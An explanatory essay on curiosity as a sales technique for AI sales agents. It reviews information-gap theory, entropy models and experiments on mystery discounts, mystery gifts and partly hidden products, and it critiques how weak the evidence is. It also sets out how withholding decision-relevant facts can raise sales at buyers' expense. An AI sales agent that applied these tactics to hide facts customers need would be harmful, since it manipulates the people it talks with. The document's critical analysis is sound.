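# Curiosity as a sales technique for AI agents: its effect on buying and when it becomes manipulation

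## The claim that a curious customer is more likely to buy

Curiosity as a sales technique means making customers want to know something about a product so that they will buy it. A salesperson, or software that converses with customers, can do this by showing something new or by telling only part of a fact. In *Computational Curiosity*, a draft book on curiosity in people and machines, Wu (2015) predicted that a sales agent that makes a customer curious about a product is more likely to sell it.

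The claim appears in one sentence of a short passage on persuasive technology, the field that designs computer systems to change people's attitudes or behaviour. Wu's other examples are a digital doll that encourages children to eat fruit and vegetables, and a virtual coach that gets elderly people to exercise. Wu supports the claim with a single study, by Wilson and colleagues in 2003, which used curiosity to get people who write small programs for their own use, such as spreadsheets, to make those programs more correct. The study is some evidence that curiosity can motivate people to put effort into a task, but little evidence that it can motivate them to buy something.

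Most of the draft is instead about giving machines their own curiosity so that they explore and learn better. Wu built a curious recommender system and found that it recommended a wider and more varied range of items while staying accurate enough. But the curiosity in that system is the algorithm's, not the customer's, and more varied recommendations don't by themselves show that customers buy more.

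Wu also does not say who the curious customer is being compared with. It could be someone who heard no pitch or someone who got the same facts straight away, and a teasing pitch might easily sell more than no pitch but less than a plain answer. Also, people who are about to buy a tent tend to have questions about tents, so curious customers would buy more often than others even if curiosity had no effect. Testing the claim requires making a randomly chosen group of customers curious and leaving the rest as they were.

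### Curiosity and its neighbours

The kind of curiosity that matters for selling is a temporary wish to know something particular. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose work Wu follows, called this specific curiosity and distinguished it from "diversive" curiosity, a general drive to seek information that mostly serves to relieve boredom. Schmitt and Lahroodi, whom Wu also cites, objected in 2008 that curiosity always has an object, and preferred to call the general appetite inquisitiveness. Their usage is more convenient here because it separates a customer's inquisitive temperament, which a seller can do very little about, from the wish to know one thing, which a seller can create and satisfy within minutes.

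Several other states look like curiosity from the outside, and a tent shop could produce any of them. Suppose the shop's agent says that two tents look identical but only one will still be waterproof after its second winter. The customer is curious if they now want to know which tent will last. Interest doesn't require an unanswered question like this. A keen camper will read the specifications of six tents because they enjoy reading about tents.

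By Berlyne's definition, surprise arises when something contradicts an expectation. For example, a customer assumes that the most expensive tent is the heaviest, and the agent shows that it is the lightest. The customer may then become curious about why it is lighter, or may not care. In suspense, the customer already knows the question, has a stake in the answer and can only wait, as when they have bid on a discontinued tent and are watching the auction run down. With fear of missing out, the customer may already know everything about the tent but worry about losing it, for example because the agent writes that two are left and the price goes up at midnight.

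Sellers often combine curiosity with the fear of missing out, as in the message "log in before midnight to see your secret price". If sales rise afterwards, nobody can tell from the sales figures which of the two caused the increase.

### Novelty and the information gap

A curiosity stimulus is anything a seller or agent says or shows to make someone curious. Berlyne studied what draws a person's attention to one of several things, and named four main properties: novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict.

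In Wu's summary of Berlyne, a thing is more novel the less often a person has met it, the longer ago they met it, and the less it resembles other things they have met. A tent that hangs from trees may therefore be novel to a customer but familiar to the shop assistant. A thing is more complex the more distinguishable parts it has and the more those parts differ, and less complex when the person takes in several parts as one unit. Conflict occurs when a thing prompts two incompatible responses, and it is greatest when the two are about equally strong, as when a customer reads a glowing review and then a damning one by an equally credible camper.

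Berlyne measured uncertainty with a formula from information theory, the entropy $H=-\sum p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability assigned to each possible outcome. If a shop promises a free gift with each order and the customer thinks four gifts are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If the customer is 97% sure the gift will be a keyring and gives three other gifts a 1% chance each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and the customer has much less to wonder about.

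Berlyne held that stimulation makes people curious only at moderate levels, because too little bores them and too much makes them anxious. The idea goes back to the inverted-U curve of the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. Saunders and Gero, who wanted software that could judge which designs were interesting, modeled the curve as a reward that rises with novelty minus a punishment that begins at higher levels of novelty. The theory gives the shape of the curve but not where it peaks for a given customer. Unless a seller can find the peak beforehand, the theory can explain a successful pitch and a failed one equally well.

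In a sales conversation, Berlyne's four properties can arouse curiosity in two ways. An agent can use novelty by showing the customer something unfamiliar, which it may do without hiding anything. It can also use an information gap, the difference between what a person knows and what they have become aware of wanting to know, which George Loewenstein's 1994 theory treats as the source of curiosity. To do this, the agent points out a fact the customer lacks and, at least for a while, does not supply it. Uncertainty and conflict mostly work through the information gap. Complexity can work either way, since a stove with eleven parts looks unusual and also raises many questions. Only the information gap depends on the customer not yet knowing something, so it is more likely to draw a charge of manipulation.

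### AI sales agents in late 2026

An AI sales agent is a language model, a program that generates text, which a seller has given instructions and a product catalogue so that it can talk with customers. Each time a customer writes something, the model generates a reply based on the new message, the seller's instructions, the conversation so far and relevant catalogue entries. The customer normally doesn't see the instructions. They are written in ordinary prose, so a seller who wants every customer to hear a half-told fact before the price can add a sentence asking for it, whereas a manager of human staff would have to retrain them.

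Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built such an agent for an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. It ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and recommended books from a real Kindle catalogue in a swipeable row. In one version, the agent put sponsored books first and described them neutrally. In another, the screen looked the same, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to pick the sponsored books.

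An agent that shops for a buyer is different from one that sells, even if the same model runs both. Shopping agents are less susceptible to online advertisements aimed at people, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), and a teaser would presumably affect them less too.

Many Americans now consult AI about shopping but seldom let it buy for them. Half of holiday shoppers planned to use AI this season for gift ideas, product research, bargains and, in some cases, the final decision, according to *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026), written for the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade body. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.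 Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion.

Retailers' own assistants are closer to what Wu had in mind, and some are involved in many sales. Wahba cites a consultancy's report that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business. Wahba also cites a statement by Walmart that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. This difference may be partly because people with long shopping lists have more reason to open an assistant.

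Advertising inside chatbots has grown faster. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and OpenAI was extending the service to 89 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that a language model interprets what the user seems to want over several turns of the conversation and runs the auction for the advertising space.

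These advertisements can now lead to a sales conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" with selected advertisers in the United States. A user who clicks an advertisement can chat with an agent that a business sponsors, ask it questions, and follow a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that this chat is labeled and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Anyone who reaches such an agent has already clicked an advertisement, and so probably arrives somewhat curious about the product.

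### Attention, engagement, choice and payment

"A higher chance of selling" can refer to four outcomes. Attention means the customer notices, opens or clicks a message. Engagement is how much time the customer spends in the interaction, or how many messages or words they write, whatever the result. Choice means the customer picks one product over the others. Payment means the customer pays for it. A curiosity stimulus might raise any of these without raising the next.

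A hypothetical shopper called Ivo opens an outdoor shop's chat window because he needs a tent, and he has a plain dome tent in mind. The agent opens by telling him that one tent in the catalogue has a feature its designer tried to remove. Ivo usually skips greetings, but he reads this one twice. Then his bus comes and he closes the window, so the message gets his attention but doesn't lead him to engage with the agent.

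Suppose instead that the bus is late. Ivo asks about the feature, gets part of an answer, and asks again. After twenty minutes he has sent eleven messages and learned a lot about tent poles, but he still wants the dome tent. A shop that judged its chats by length would count this one as a success, even though Ivo's curiosity had no effect on his choice.

Or the story persuades him to put the tent with the odd feature in his basket instead of the dome, but he buys neither when he sees the delivery charge. If he had bought the odd one, its maker would have gained a sale, but the shop would only have sold one tent in place of another. If both tents cost the same, the shop would have taken in no more money than it would have without the story.

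Published figures often cover only the first part of this sequence. In *The Wizard of Curiosities*, Vicente, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) added fun facts to an Alexa assistant that guided people through recipes and household repairs. At the end of a step, the assistant asked whether the user would like to hear one. Users who accepted at least one rated the conversation 3.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.55 for those who declined or ignored the offer and 3.62 for those whose version had no fun facts. Vicente and colleagues concede that people who accepted were probably enjoying themselves already. A fairer comparison includes everyone who had the version with fun facts, whether they accepted or not. Their average works out at about 3.83, still above 3.62, so the offer probably did please people a little. However, the ratings don't measure how much time or money people spent, and the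 assistant had nothing to sell.

Adobe's data on American online shopping include purchases. *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (Adobe, 2026) reports that on Cyber Monday 2026, people who reached a shop's site from an AI service spent 94% more time browsing than other visitors and were 67% more likely to put something in their carts. Their visits ended in a purchase 72% more often. But these figures compare different people. Someone who has already asked a chatbot which tent to buy is closer to buying than someone who arrived from social media, and Adobe did not measure why people clicked.

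In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion by an AI agent led more people to choose sponsored books but had no clear effect on whether they would give up money to keep a book. The researchers had not told the models to use curiosity in particular. Of the people who talked to the agent with instructions to persuade, 61.2% picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top. Each participant then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. Across the five versions of the experiment, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between versions were small enough to be chance.

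## How a gap in knowledge produces the wish to close it

Suppose the outdoor shop tells Ivo that his basket has earned a mystery discount of 20%, 40% or 60%, and that he will see which at the checkout. He now wants to know, though a minute earlier he knew even less about his discount and didn't mind. The best-known explanation is the information-gap theory, which Loewenstein (1994) proposed in *The psychology of curiosity*.

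### From reference point to relief

The process starts with a reference point, which is how much the person wants to know. *The Psychology of Curiosity*, Smus's summary of Loewenstein's paper, compares this to the way people judge their wealth against their neighbours' and seldom against a billionaire's. Ivo doesn't want to know as much about tent fabric as a textile chemist does, but he would like to know what discount other customers get. By naming three possible discounts, the shop has raised his reference point to a level he can expect to reach.

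To become curious, a customer also has to notice that they know less than they want to. As people learn about a subject, their attention tends to shift, fairly abruptly, from what they know to what they are missing, so complete ignorance rarely makes anyone curious. A wrong guess can cause this shift. Smus describes a study in which some people guessed which American states lie furthest east, north and south, and learned at once whether they were right. They became more curious than people who had not guessed. A sales agent could copy this by asking which of two tents will leak first and then telling the customer that they picked the wrong one.

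Loewenstein listed several other triggers, among them riddles, unfinished stories, broken expectations and words on the tip of the tongue. Another is seeing that someone else knows something we don't, as when a stranger chuckles over a newspaper. A sales agent nearly always knows something the customer doesn't, because it has the catalogue.

Noticing the gap is unpleasant, according to Loewenstein, who called curiosity a "cognitively induced deprivation". The evidence for this is mixed. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* (2021) reports that people playing lotteries were more curious and less happy the less certain the outcome was, whether they stood to gain or to lose. But it made no difference whether they knew that they would see the outcome. If the unanswered question bothered them, the promise of an answer should have helped, so they may simply have disliked uncertainty.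 Noordewier (2020) holds that curiosity mixes a wish to be rid of uncertainty with a wish to discover something new, and that it feels good or bad depending on which is stronger. Ivo could well enjoy the walk to the checkout, since he will get at least 20% off.

Any discomfort the gap causes makes a person look for the answer, and finding it ends the discomfort. Loewenstein thought a good theory of curiosity had to explain why it is intense but brief, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it so often disappoints. The relief may also be short. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) points out that eating makes people less hungry, whereas an answer can reveal further gaps and set off another search.

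The theory explains why Ivo wants to know the size of his discount, but not why he would want a tent. He goes to the checkout because the shop shows the discount there. If the agent told him the discount in the chat window, his curiosity would end, and he would be no closer to paying unless he liked the discount.

### Measuring the gap in bits

Loewenstein proposed measuring the gap with entropy, which Berlyne had used to measure uncertainty. If Ivo thinks the three discounts are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent reveals that the discount isn't 20%, two equally likely values remain and the entropy falls to 1 bit. When the checkout page shows 40%, the entropy falls to 0.

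Both the absolute and the relative size of the gap matter in the theory. Someone who can name four of the five American states on the Pacific and someone who can name 49 of all 50 are each missing one state, but the first person has the larger gap because that state is a fifth of the list rather than a fiftieth. Someone who can name 40 of the 50 is also missing a fifth, but has a larger gap than the first person because ten states are missing. After the agent's hint, Ivo's gap is 1 bit in absolute terms and 63% of what it was.

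Hints often increase curiosity even though they reduce the amount of missing information, so a seller who tells customers as little as possible may not make them more curious. In another study that Smus describes, people could uncover the squares of a grid. They opened more squares when the squares were parts of a single animal than when each hid a different animal. When the squares form one animal, each uncovered square makes the next more informative, and at some point one more may be enough to identify it. *Shopping under the influence of curiosity* (Hill, Fombelle and Sirianni, 2015) found that shoppers, too, were more curious about a mystery product when they had moderate information about it than when they had very little.

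Entropy also doesn't depend on what the possible answers are. If the agent had ruled out 60% instead of 20%, Ivo's uncertainty would have fallen by the same amount, from 1.58 bits to 1. But his expected discount would have dropped from 40% to 30%, whereas the first hint raised it to 50%. He would probably not be equally eager to see the number in both cases. A mystery discount of 20%, 21% or 22% has the same entropy as his, and so does the same mystery discount offered to a stranger. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) varied the expected value of an outcome separately from the uncertainty about it, and concluded that people have several different motives for wanting to know, so no single measure of uncertainty can predict their curiosity.

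An experiment with trivia questions is often taken as support for the entropy measure. In 2009, Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, put 19 students in a brain scanner and showed them 40 questions. The students guessed each answer silently, rated how curious they were on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated how confident they were in their guess. Curiosity was highest when confidence was near 50%. On the curve that Kang and colleagues fitted to the ratings,

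$$\text{curiosity} = -0.49 - 0.39P + 4.77P(1-P),$$

where $P$ is confidence and curiosity is in standard deviations from each student's own average, the peak comes at a confidence of about 46%. There, students were about half a standard deviation more curious than usual. They were about half a standard deviation less curious than usual when sure that their guess was wrong, and almost 0.9 less when sure that it was right.

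The term $P(1-P)$ rises and falls with the entropy of just two outcomes, whether the guess is right or wrong. A student who has no idea which of a hundred rivers is the answer is almost certain that the guess is wrong, so the student's uncertainty counts as low, even though their entropy over all the possible rivers is at its maximum. The experiment therefore shows low curiosity where Ivo's kind of entropy would be highest. Even the two-outcome version had a correlation of only 0.44 with curiosity, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

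Later work has not settled how curiosity depends on the size of the gap. FitzGibbon and colleagues found the research very inconsistent. In some studies people were most curious when they were close to the answer, in others when they had a middling amount of knowledge, and in others when the gap was large. Hsiung (2023) tracked people's curiosity as a line drawing gradually took shape. How curiosity related to confidence depended on how many different guesses the drawing attracted and on whether the person's own guess was right. Even so, entropy is still the most common formal model of curiosity, according to Buyalskaya and Camerer in *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity*.

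Russell Golman and Loewenstein later built a fuller model that keeps entropy but adds attention and the pleasantness of the answers. In outline, each open question on a person's mind contributes

$$w\,(\bar v - H)$$

to how well off the person feels. Here $H$ is the entropy of the question, $\bar v$ is how pleasant the possible answers are to think about, averaged by their probability, and $w$ is how much attention the question is getting. Attention increases with how much depends on the answer, how prominent the question is, and how surprising the news was. The wish for an answer is the difference between how well off the person expects to feel with it and how well off they feel without it.

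Before the shop's message, $w$ is zero for Ivo's discount and he feels nothing about it. Suppose the message raises $w$ to 1. Learning the number would remove 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and since the average pleasantness of the answer is the same before and after, he expects to gain 1.58 units. If the agent mentions the discount again and $w$ rises to 2, he expects to gain 3.16, although his uncertainty is unchanged. So an agent can make a customer more curious by repeatedly raising a question, without hiding anything more. In the model, hints can also increase curiosity if they raise attention by more than they reduce uncertainty.

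In the full model, learning an answer also draws attention to it, so good news pleases more, and bad news hurts more, than only suspecting it did. People should therefore seek answers they expect to like and sometimes avoid others. *The demand for and avoidance of information* reports five experiments that tested the model with 2,361 participants. People wanted information more when it was important, prominent or likely to be good news. However, attention is hard to measure separately, and anyone who infers it from how curious a customer was can make the formula fit almost any result.

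### What people give up for an answer

Kang and colleagues also tested whether curious people would give up tokens or time for answers. They gave ten students 25 tokens and 50 trivia questions, and each answer took one token. Another 20 students had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for an answer, without knowing how long, and could skip ahead if they gave it up. Both groups spent tokens or waited more often for the answers they were more curious about, and this pattern held for 28 of the 30 students. A rise of one standard deviation in curiosity was associated with 3.7 more seconds of waiting.

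The tokens had no cash value, so a student who spent one gave up only the answer to another question. The experiment shows that students preferred answers they were curious about to other answers, but it doesn't show that they would have bought either kind.

Curiosity also helped the students remember. In a separate experiment with 16 students, 12 came back 11 to 16 days later for a memory test. When they had first guessed wrong, they were more likely to recall the right answer if they had been curious about it. If this applies to buying tents, a customer may remember an agent's answer to their question longer than a line from the specifications, which could matter to a shop whose customers take two weeks to decide.

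In other experiments, people have paid for information they could not use. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe two studies of a computerised card game in which players paid to see their cards early, although this could not change what they won. In a different game, players pumped up a virtual balloon for money and could then find out how much further they could have pumped it. They exerted themselves, accepted delays and paid money to learn this, and felt worse for knowing it. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) later used brain scans to study the same urge to find out what might have been, in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*.

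Disagreement can also make people give up something to satisfy their curiosity. Smus reports an experiment in which teachers put schoolchildren into groups meant either to argue about a topic or to agree on it. Of the children who had argued, 45% gave up their break to watch a film, compared with 18% of the others.

Curiosity can even lead people to accept pain. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) had 54 students wait in a laboratory room with ten pens, supposedly left over from an earlier study. For half of the students, five pens had red stickers, meaning they would give an electric shock when clicked, and five had green stickers, meaning they wouldn't. For the rest, all ten had yellow stickers, and the students knew only that some would shock them. The shocks were about 60 volts, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*.

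Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students who didn't know which pens were live clicked about five, while those who did know clicked about one green pen and two red ones, which were live. The groups differed clearly in clicks but less in pain. If half of the yellow pens, the uncertain ones, were live, five clicks would give two and a half shocks on average, compared with two for the students who knew. Oddly, the informed students also preferred the red pens. Presumably some of them wanted to know what the shock felt like, so the stickers hadn't satisfied all their curiosity.

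Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* gives another possible explanation for the result, which is that students just wanted to try one live pen and one dead one. They could do so in two clicks if the pens had red and green stickers, but would often need more if all the stickers were yellow. Hsee and Ruan therefore ran a second experiment in which every student saw ten pens of each colour. The students clicked 42% of the yellow pens and only 14% of the others. Students who only wanted a sample, or were clicking at random to pass the time, would have had no reason to prefer yellow.

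In a third experiment, people sat at a screen with 48 buttons. Some buttons played the sound of running water, some played fingernails on a chalkboard, and those with a question mark could play either. People whose buttons mostly had question marks clicked about 39 buttons, while people whose buttons mostly had labels clicked about 28. The first group also felt less happy afterwards. A fourth experiment, run online, used hidden pictures of cockroaches and other insects. People who first had to predict how they would feel about looking clicked on fewer pictures and ended up happier. Asking for this prediction is a simple way to curb unwise curiosity, but a seller has little incentive to do it.

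Hsee and Ruan randomly assigned people to uncertainty in the first pen experiment, so not knowing caused the extra clicks. It is less clear whether the effect would be as strong in another setting. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), people who were supposed to be enjoying their own thoughts could give themselves several kinds of shock, including one of random strength. They showed no clear preference for the random one. Most tried every kind, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. This was not a repeat of the pen experiment, but it suggests that people who can explore several things do not always pick the most uncertain.

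In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people videos of magic tricks and asked how curious they were to learn the secret. After each trick, a wheel of fortune displayed the odds of winning a gamble, which ranged from about one in six to five in six. Participants could refuse to gamble. Those who gambled and won might learn how the trick worked, while those who lost could expect an electric shock at the end of the session, having already felt a sample. On other rounds the prize was food, and the researchers had asked everyone not to eat beforehand.

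People gambled less when a shock was more likely, so they minded the shocks. At any given risk of a shock, they gambled more when they were more curious. For the magic tricks, a one-unit rise in the curiosity rating roughly tripled the odds that someone would accept the gamble.

Curious participants understood the risk they were taking. To test whether curiosity made people think they were more likely to win, Lau and colleagues asked 29 new participants to estimate their chances before each decision. For the magic tricks, the estimates were about 175 times more probable under a statistical model that ignored curiosity than under one that included it. Another 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. They also accepted more risk when they were more curious, although the appeal of the food had a stronger effect than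 curiosity.

The scans showed more activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, when people accepted a gamble, whether the prize was food or a secret. FitzGibbon and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the scans, take this as evidence that curiosity can produce an urge to have something, separate from any expectation of enjoying it. The scans can't show that the two are separate, since the striatum may be responding to expected enjoyment. The balloon game is better evidence, because players paid for knowledge that made them feel worse. The urge seems stronger when the answer is available immediately. In a study that FitzGibbon and colleagues cite, people were more willing to hear unflattering things about themselves if they could hear them now than if they had to wait.

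The experiments with trivia and magic tricks share a weakness. They compared questions or tricks that a person was curious about with ones that the same person was not curious about, and the first kind may also have been more entertaining. The researchers did not take a single question or trick and make only some people curious about it. Also, none of the answers concerned a purchase.

### What a fact is worth to a buyer

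The secret of a magic trick is useless to almost everyone who learns it. A shopper's questions are often different, because the answer can change what the shopper buys. The value of information is how much better a person's decision is expected to turn out if they know a fact beforehand. If $u(a,s)$ is the result of taking action $a$ when the unknown fact is $s$, the value of learning $s$ is

$$V = E\big[\max_a u(a,s)\big] - \max_a E\big[u(a,s)\big].$$

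In the first term, the person learns the fact and then chooses the best action. In the second, they must choose without knowing the fact, so the best choice is the action with the highest average result.

Suppose a product costs $100. It is worth $130 to half of the people who consider it and $80 to the other half, depending on some fact about it, and nobody can tell beforehand which half they are in. A customer who buys without knowing the fact has an even chance of gaining $30 or losing $20, for an average gain of $5. Not buying gains nothing, so everyone buys. If customers know the fact, those for whom the product is worth $130 buy it and gain $30, and the rest keep their money. The average gain is then $15, which is $10 more than without the fact, so the fact is worth $10 to each customer.

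With 1,000 customers, a seller who withholds the fact sells 1,000 units, and one who explains it sells 500. Withholding the fact doubles sales, although no customer in the example is curious or even needs to know that there is a fact to ask about. The extra 500 buyers each lose $20, or $10,000 in total, so the fact would have been worth an average of $10 to each of the 1,000 customers.

Withholding the fact doesn't always help the seller. At a price of $110, a customer who buys without knowing it has an even chance of gaining $20 or losing $30. The average result is a $5 loss, so nobody buys, whereas half of the customers would buy if they knew. In this example, the seller gains from withholding the fact only if the price is below $105, which is low enough for an uninformed customer to take the risk. The example also assumes that customers care only about the average result, cannot return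 the product, and infer nothing from the seller's silence.

A fact that can't change the decision is worth nothing as information, however uncertain it is. If the product were worth either $130 or $120, customers would still face 1 bit of uncertainty, but they would buy at $100 either way. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* (1967) makes the point with a used car: how much someone would pay to learn whether it needs a valve job depends on whether they think they could buy the car. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, discuss measuring uncertainty by how much worse a person does than someone who knows everything. By that measure, the uncertainty in the original example costs $10 and the uncertainty between $130 and $120 costs nothing.

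People can therefore be much more curious about a fact than its usefulness justifies. If Ivo would buy his tent at any discount of 20% or more, learning the number early cannot improve his decision, but he may still spend ten minutes trying to get it out of the agent. People in the experiments risked shocks to learn things that were even less useful. People can also lack curiosity about facts that matter to them. The delivery charge that once made Ivo abandon his basket was worth knowing from the start, but he had not thought to wonder about it. An agent that follows a customer's curiosity may miss the facts that the customer most needs.

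The $100 example also shows why a rise in sales after a seller withholds something does not prove that curiosity caused it. Suppose a shop tells one group of customers the fact at once, and half of them buy. It tells a second group only that the product has a secret, which they will learn after paying, and all of them buy. A third group, told neither the fact nor that there is a secret, would also all buy, so hiding the fact is enough to explain the higher sales. To measure what curiosity adds, the shop could tease a fourth group and then tell them the fact before they pay. These customers would know as much as the first group when they decide, so if more of them buy, it cannot be because they didn't know the fact.

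## Experiments in which curiosity raised buying or the wish to buy

Few experiments on curiosity and selling have involved customers spending their own money. In most, people only click on a picture of a product, take it for free, or say how likely they would be to buy it.

### Mystery products and mystery discounts

A mystery appeal is an offer in which the seller deliberately withholds some information about the product, gift or discount. One example is Ivo's discount of 20%, 40% or 60%, which copies one that Hill and colleagues tested. They also tested a mystery product by showing 49 undergraduates a website based on a real shop. The shop offered to send them a randomly chosen item from its stock for $10, and to refund the difference if the item was worth less. Twenty-three students saw little more than this offer. The other 26 also saw a list of possible items, such as a board game or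 a handmade necklace, and pictures of three items the shop had recently sent: a low-quality camera, a remote-control car and a pair of gloves.

The students with more information were more curious, at 3.25 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55, but not clearly more willing to buy. They rated their likelihood of buying the mystery item at 2.17 on average, compared with 1.88 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a real effect.

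Hill and colleagues nonetheless concluded that curiosity had increased the wish to buy, because the more curious students were also more willing to buy. However, the researchers had randomly assigned the information students received, not how curious they were. A student who likes the idea of a surprise in the post will probably report both more curiosity and a greater wish to buy. This overlap was more likely because the curiosity score averaged five ratings, including how excited and how enthusiastic the student felt. The extra information also changed what the students could hope to receive, so some may have wanted to buy just because they hoped for a remote-control car.

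In the more informative discount experiment, Hill and colleagues asked 105 Americans on an online panel to imagine that their favourite clothing shop had emailed them a mystery discount of 20%, 40% or 60%. Fifty learned straight away that they had got 40%. The other 55 read that the shop would reveal their discount at the checkout. Everybody then browsed a real clothing shop's website and listed the items they would buy with the discount, along with their prices. The 55 learned that they had also got 40% only after they had made their lists.

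Before shopping, the people who did not yet know their discount rated their curiosity at 4.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.66 for those who did. After shopping, everyone rated how much the discount had motivated them to buy more items and more expensive ones. Those who had shopped without knowing their discount averaged 5.17 and the others 4.30, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Hill and colleagues therefore advise shops to keep a mystery discount secret until the checkout, as Ivo's shop does.

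This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the mystery-product experiment. The researchers decided at random who would stay curious, and all the participants knew their discount when they answered. But the question doesn't suit the people who had to wait. They had picked their clothes before they knew the discount, so learning that it was 40% can't have led them to pick more. They may have been reporting how pleased they were with news they had just heard, whereas the others had heard it before they started shopping. Nobody bought anything, and Hill and colleagues did not report whether curious people picked more clothes or more expensive ones, although they could have checked this from the lists of items and prices.

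The people who had waited were also slightly more satisfied with their discount (5.63 compared with 5.14), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hill and colleagues suggest that curiosity is pleasant and that this pleasure made people like the discount more. Chicago Booth Review's *How Companies Can Cash In on Uncertainty* (2026) describes research by Beidi Hu, Siyuan Yin and Alice Moon that points to another explanation. They found that people who make a purchase involving some uncertainty tend to compare their deal with a worse one they might have got. Someone who has just learned that the discount is 40% could be relieved that it wasn't 20%, even if they had never been curious about it.

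Hill and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that the people who waited had become attached to the clothes in their baskets. They repeated the experiment with 31 students and asked how attached they felt. Attachment did not explain the result, but 31 students are too few to rule it out.

An older experiment comes closer to payment, because people had to forgo money to satisfy their curiosity. In 2007, van Dijk and Zeelenberg had people choose between money and a sealed package. As Hill and colleagues describe it, people who received a hint about the contents and knew they would never find out the rest if they took the money were more curious and more likely to choose the package. But a hint can also make a package sound more valuable, so curiosity may not account for the whole effect.

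### Free gifts that the customer cannot see

Shops can also keep a free gift a mystery. In 2010, Goldsmith and Amir found that buyers respond as well to an uncertain promotion as to its best possible outcome, according to Shen, Hsee and Talloen (2018). Suppose a shop gives half of its tent buyers a $2 torch and the other half a $4 lantern, without saying in advance which they will get. If Goldsmith and Amir are right, the mystery gift would attract customers as strongly as a guaranteed lantern, but cost the shop an average of $3 instead of $4.

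Goldsmith and Amir attributed this to innate optimism, which leads people who don't know which gift they will get to implicitly expect the better one. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, Goldsmith compared it to buying a lottery ticket and pointed out that most buyers never work out the odds. But people disliked the uncertain offer when one of the two prizes was worth much more than the other. Participants in the experiments imagined that they could buy a product.

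If optimism explains the result, curiosity may have little to do with it, because a customer who assumes that the gift will be the lantern has little to wonder about. A shop could use this optimism just by mentioning both gifts, but to use curiosity it would have to get the customer to think about which one was in the box.

Mystery gifts can also lower sales. In field and laboratory studies reported in *An Investigation of the Effectiveness of Uncertainty in Marketing Promotions Involving Free Gifts*, Laran and Tsiros (2013) found that not knowing which free gift they would get made people more likely to buy when they decided by feeling, but less likely when they decided by reasoning. So a mystery gift might help to sell Ivo camp lights that he likes the look of, but put him off while he is comparing the waterproofing of two tents. Hill and colleagues add that people in these studies preferred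 to have a picture or description of the possible gifts.

Shen and colleagues note that in most research, people dislike uncertainty about what they stand to gain. Mystery gifts are one exception, so a seller would be unwise to assume that customers generally prefer a mystery.

### Pictures that hide part of the product

Carmakers often advertise a new model by showing only part of it. Julio Sevilla and Robert Meyer ran six experiments to test whether this makes people like a product more. Weingarden (2020) summarised the experiments for the American Marketing Association in *The Art of Product Concealment in Online Retail*.

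In one experiment, 190 students saw a picture of a futuristic car revealed one sixth at a time. At each stage they rated their interest in seeing the whole picture and said whether they would rather have the picture or a candy bar. Their interest tripled from 1.58 on a ten-point scale, when one sixth was visible, to 4.92, when four sixths were, and then fell to 4.09. The share who preferred the picture to the candy bar rose only from 42% to 51%, then fell back to 42%.

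In another experiment, 152 online workers saw either a whole concept car or half of it. Those who saw half were more curious about seeing the car in person and liked its looks better. They also rated themselves more likely to buy it, at 4.38 on a nine-point scale compared with 3.24, a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Sevilla and Meyer also showed each of 573 people between one and six photographs of a running shoe, taken from different angles. People rated the shoe's looks highest after seeing four photographs, at 5.83 out of nine, compared with 4.24 after one and 4.97 after six.

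Sevilla and Meyer argue that curiosity feels good and that people transfer the feeling to the product. People may also want the product because they imagine the hidden part as more attractive than it is. Sevilla and Meyer agree that such guesses matter and think hiding part of a product helps only if the visible part looks promising. They tested this with computer-generated faces. When the face was attractive, 29% of students would give up a candy bar to see the whole face after seeing one sixth of it, and 49% would after seeing four sixths. When the face was unattractive, the share fell from 24% to 15%.

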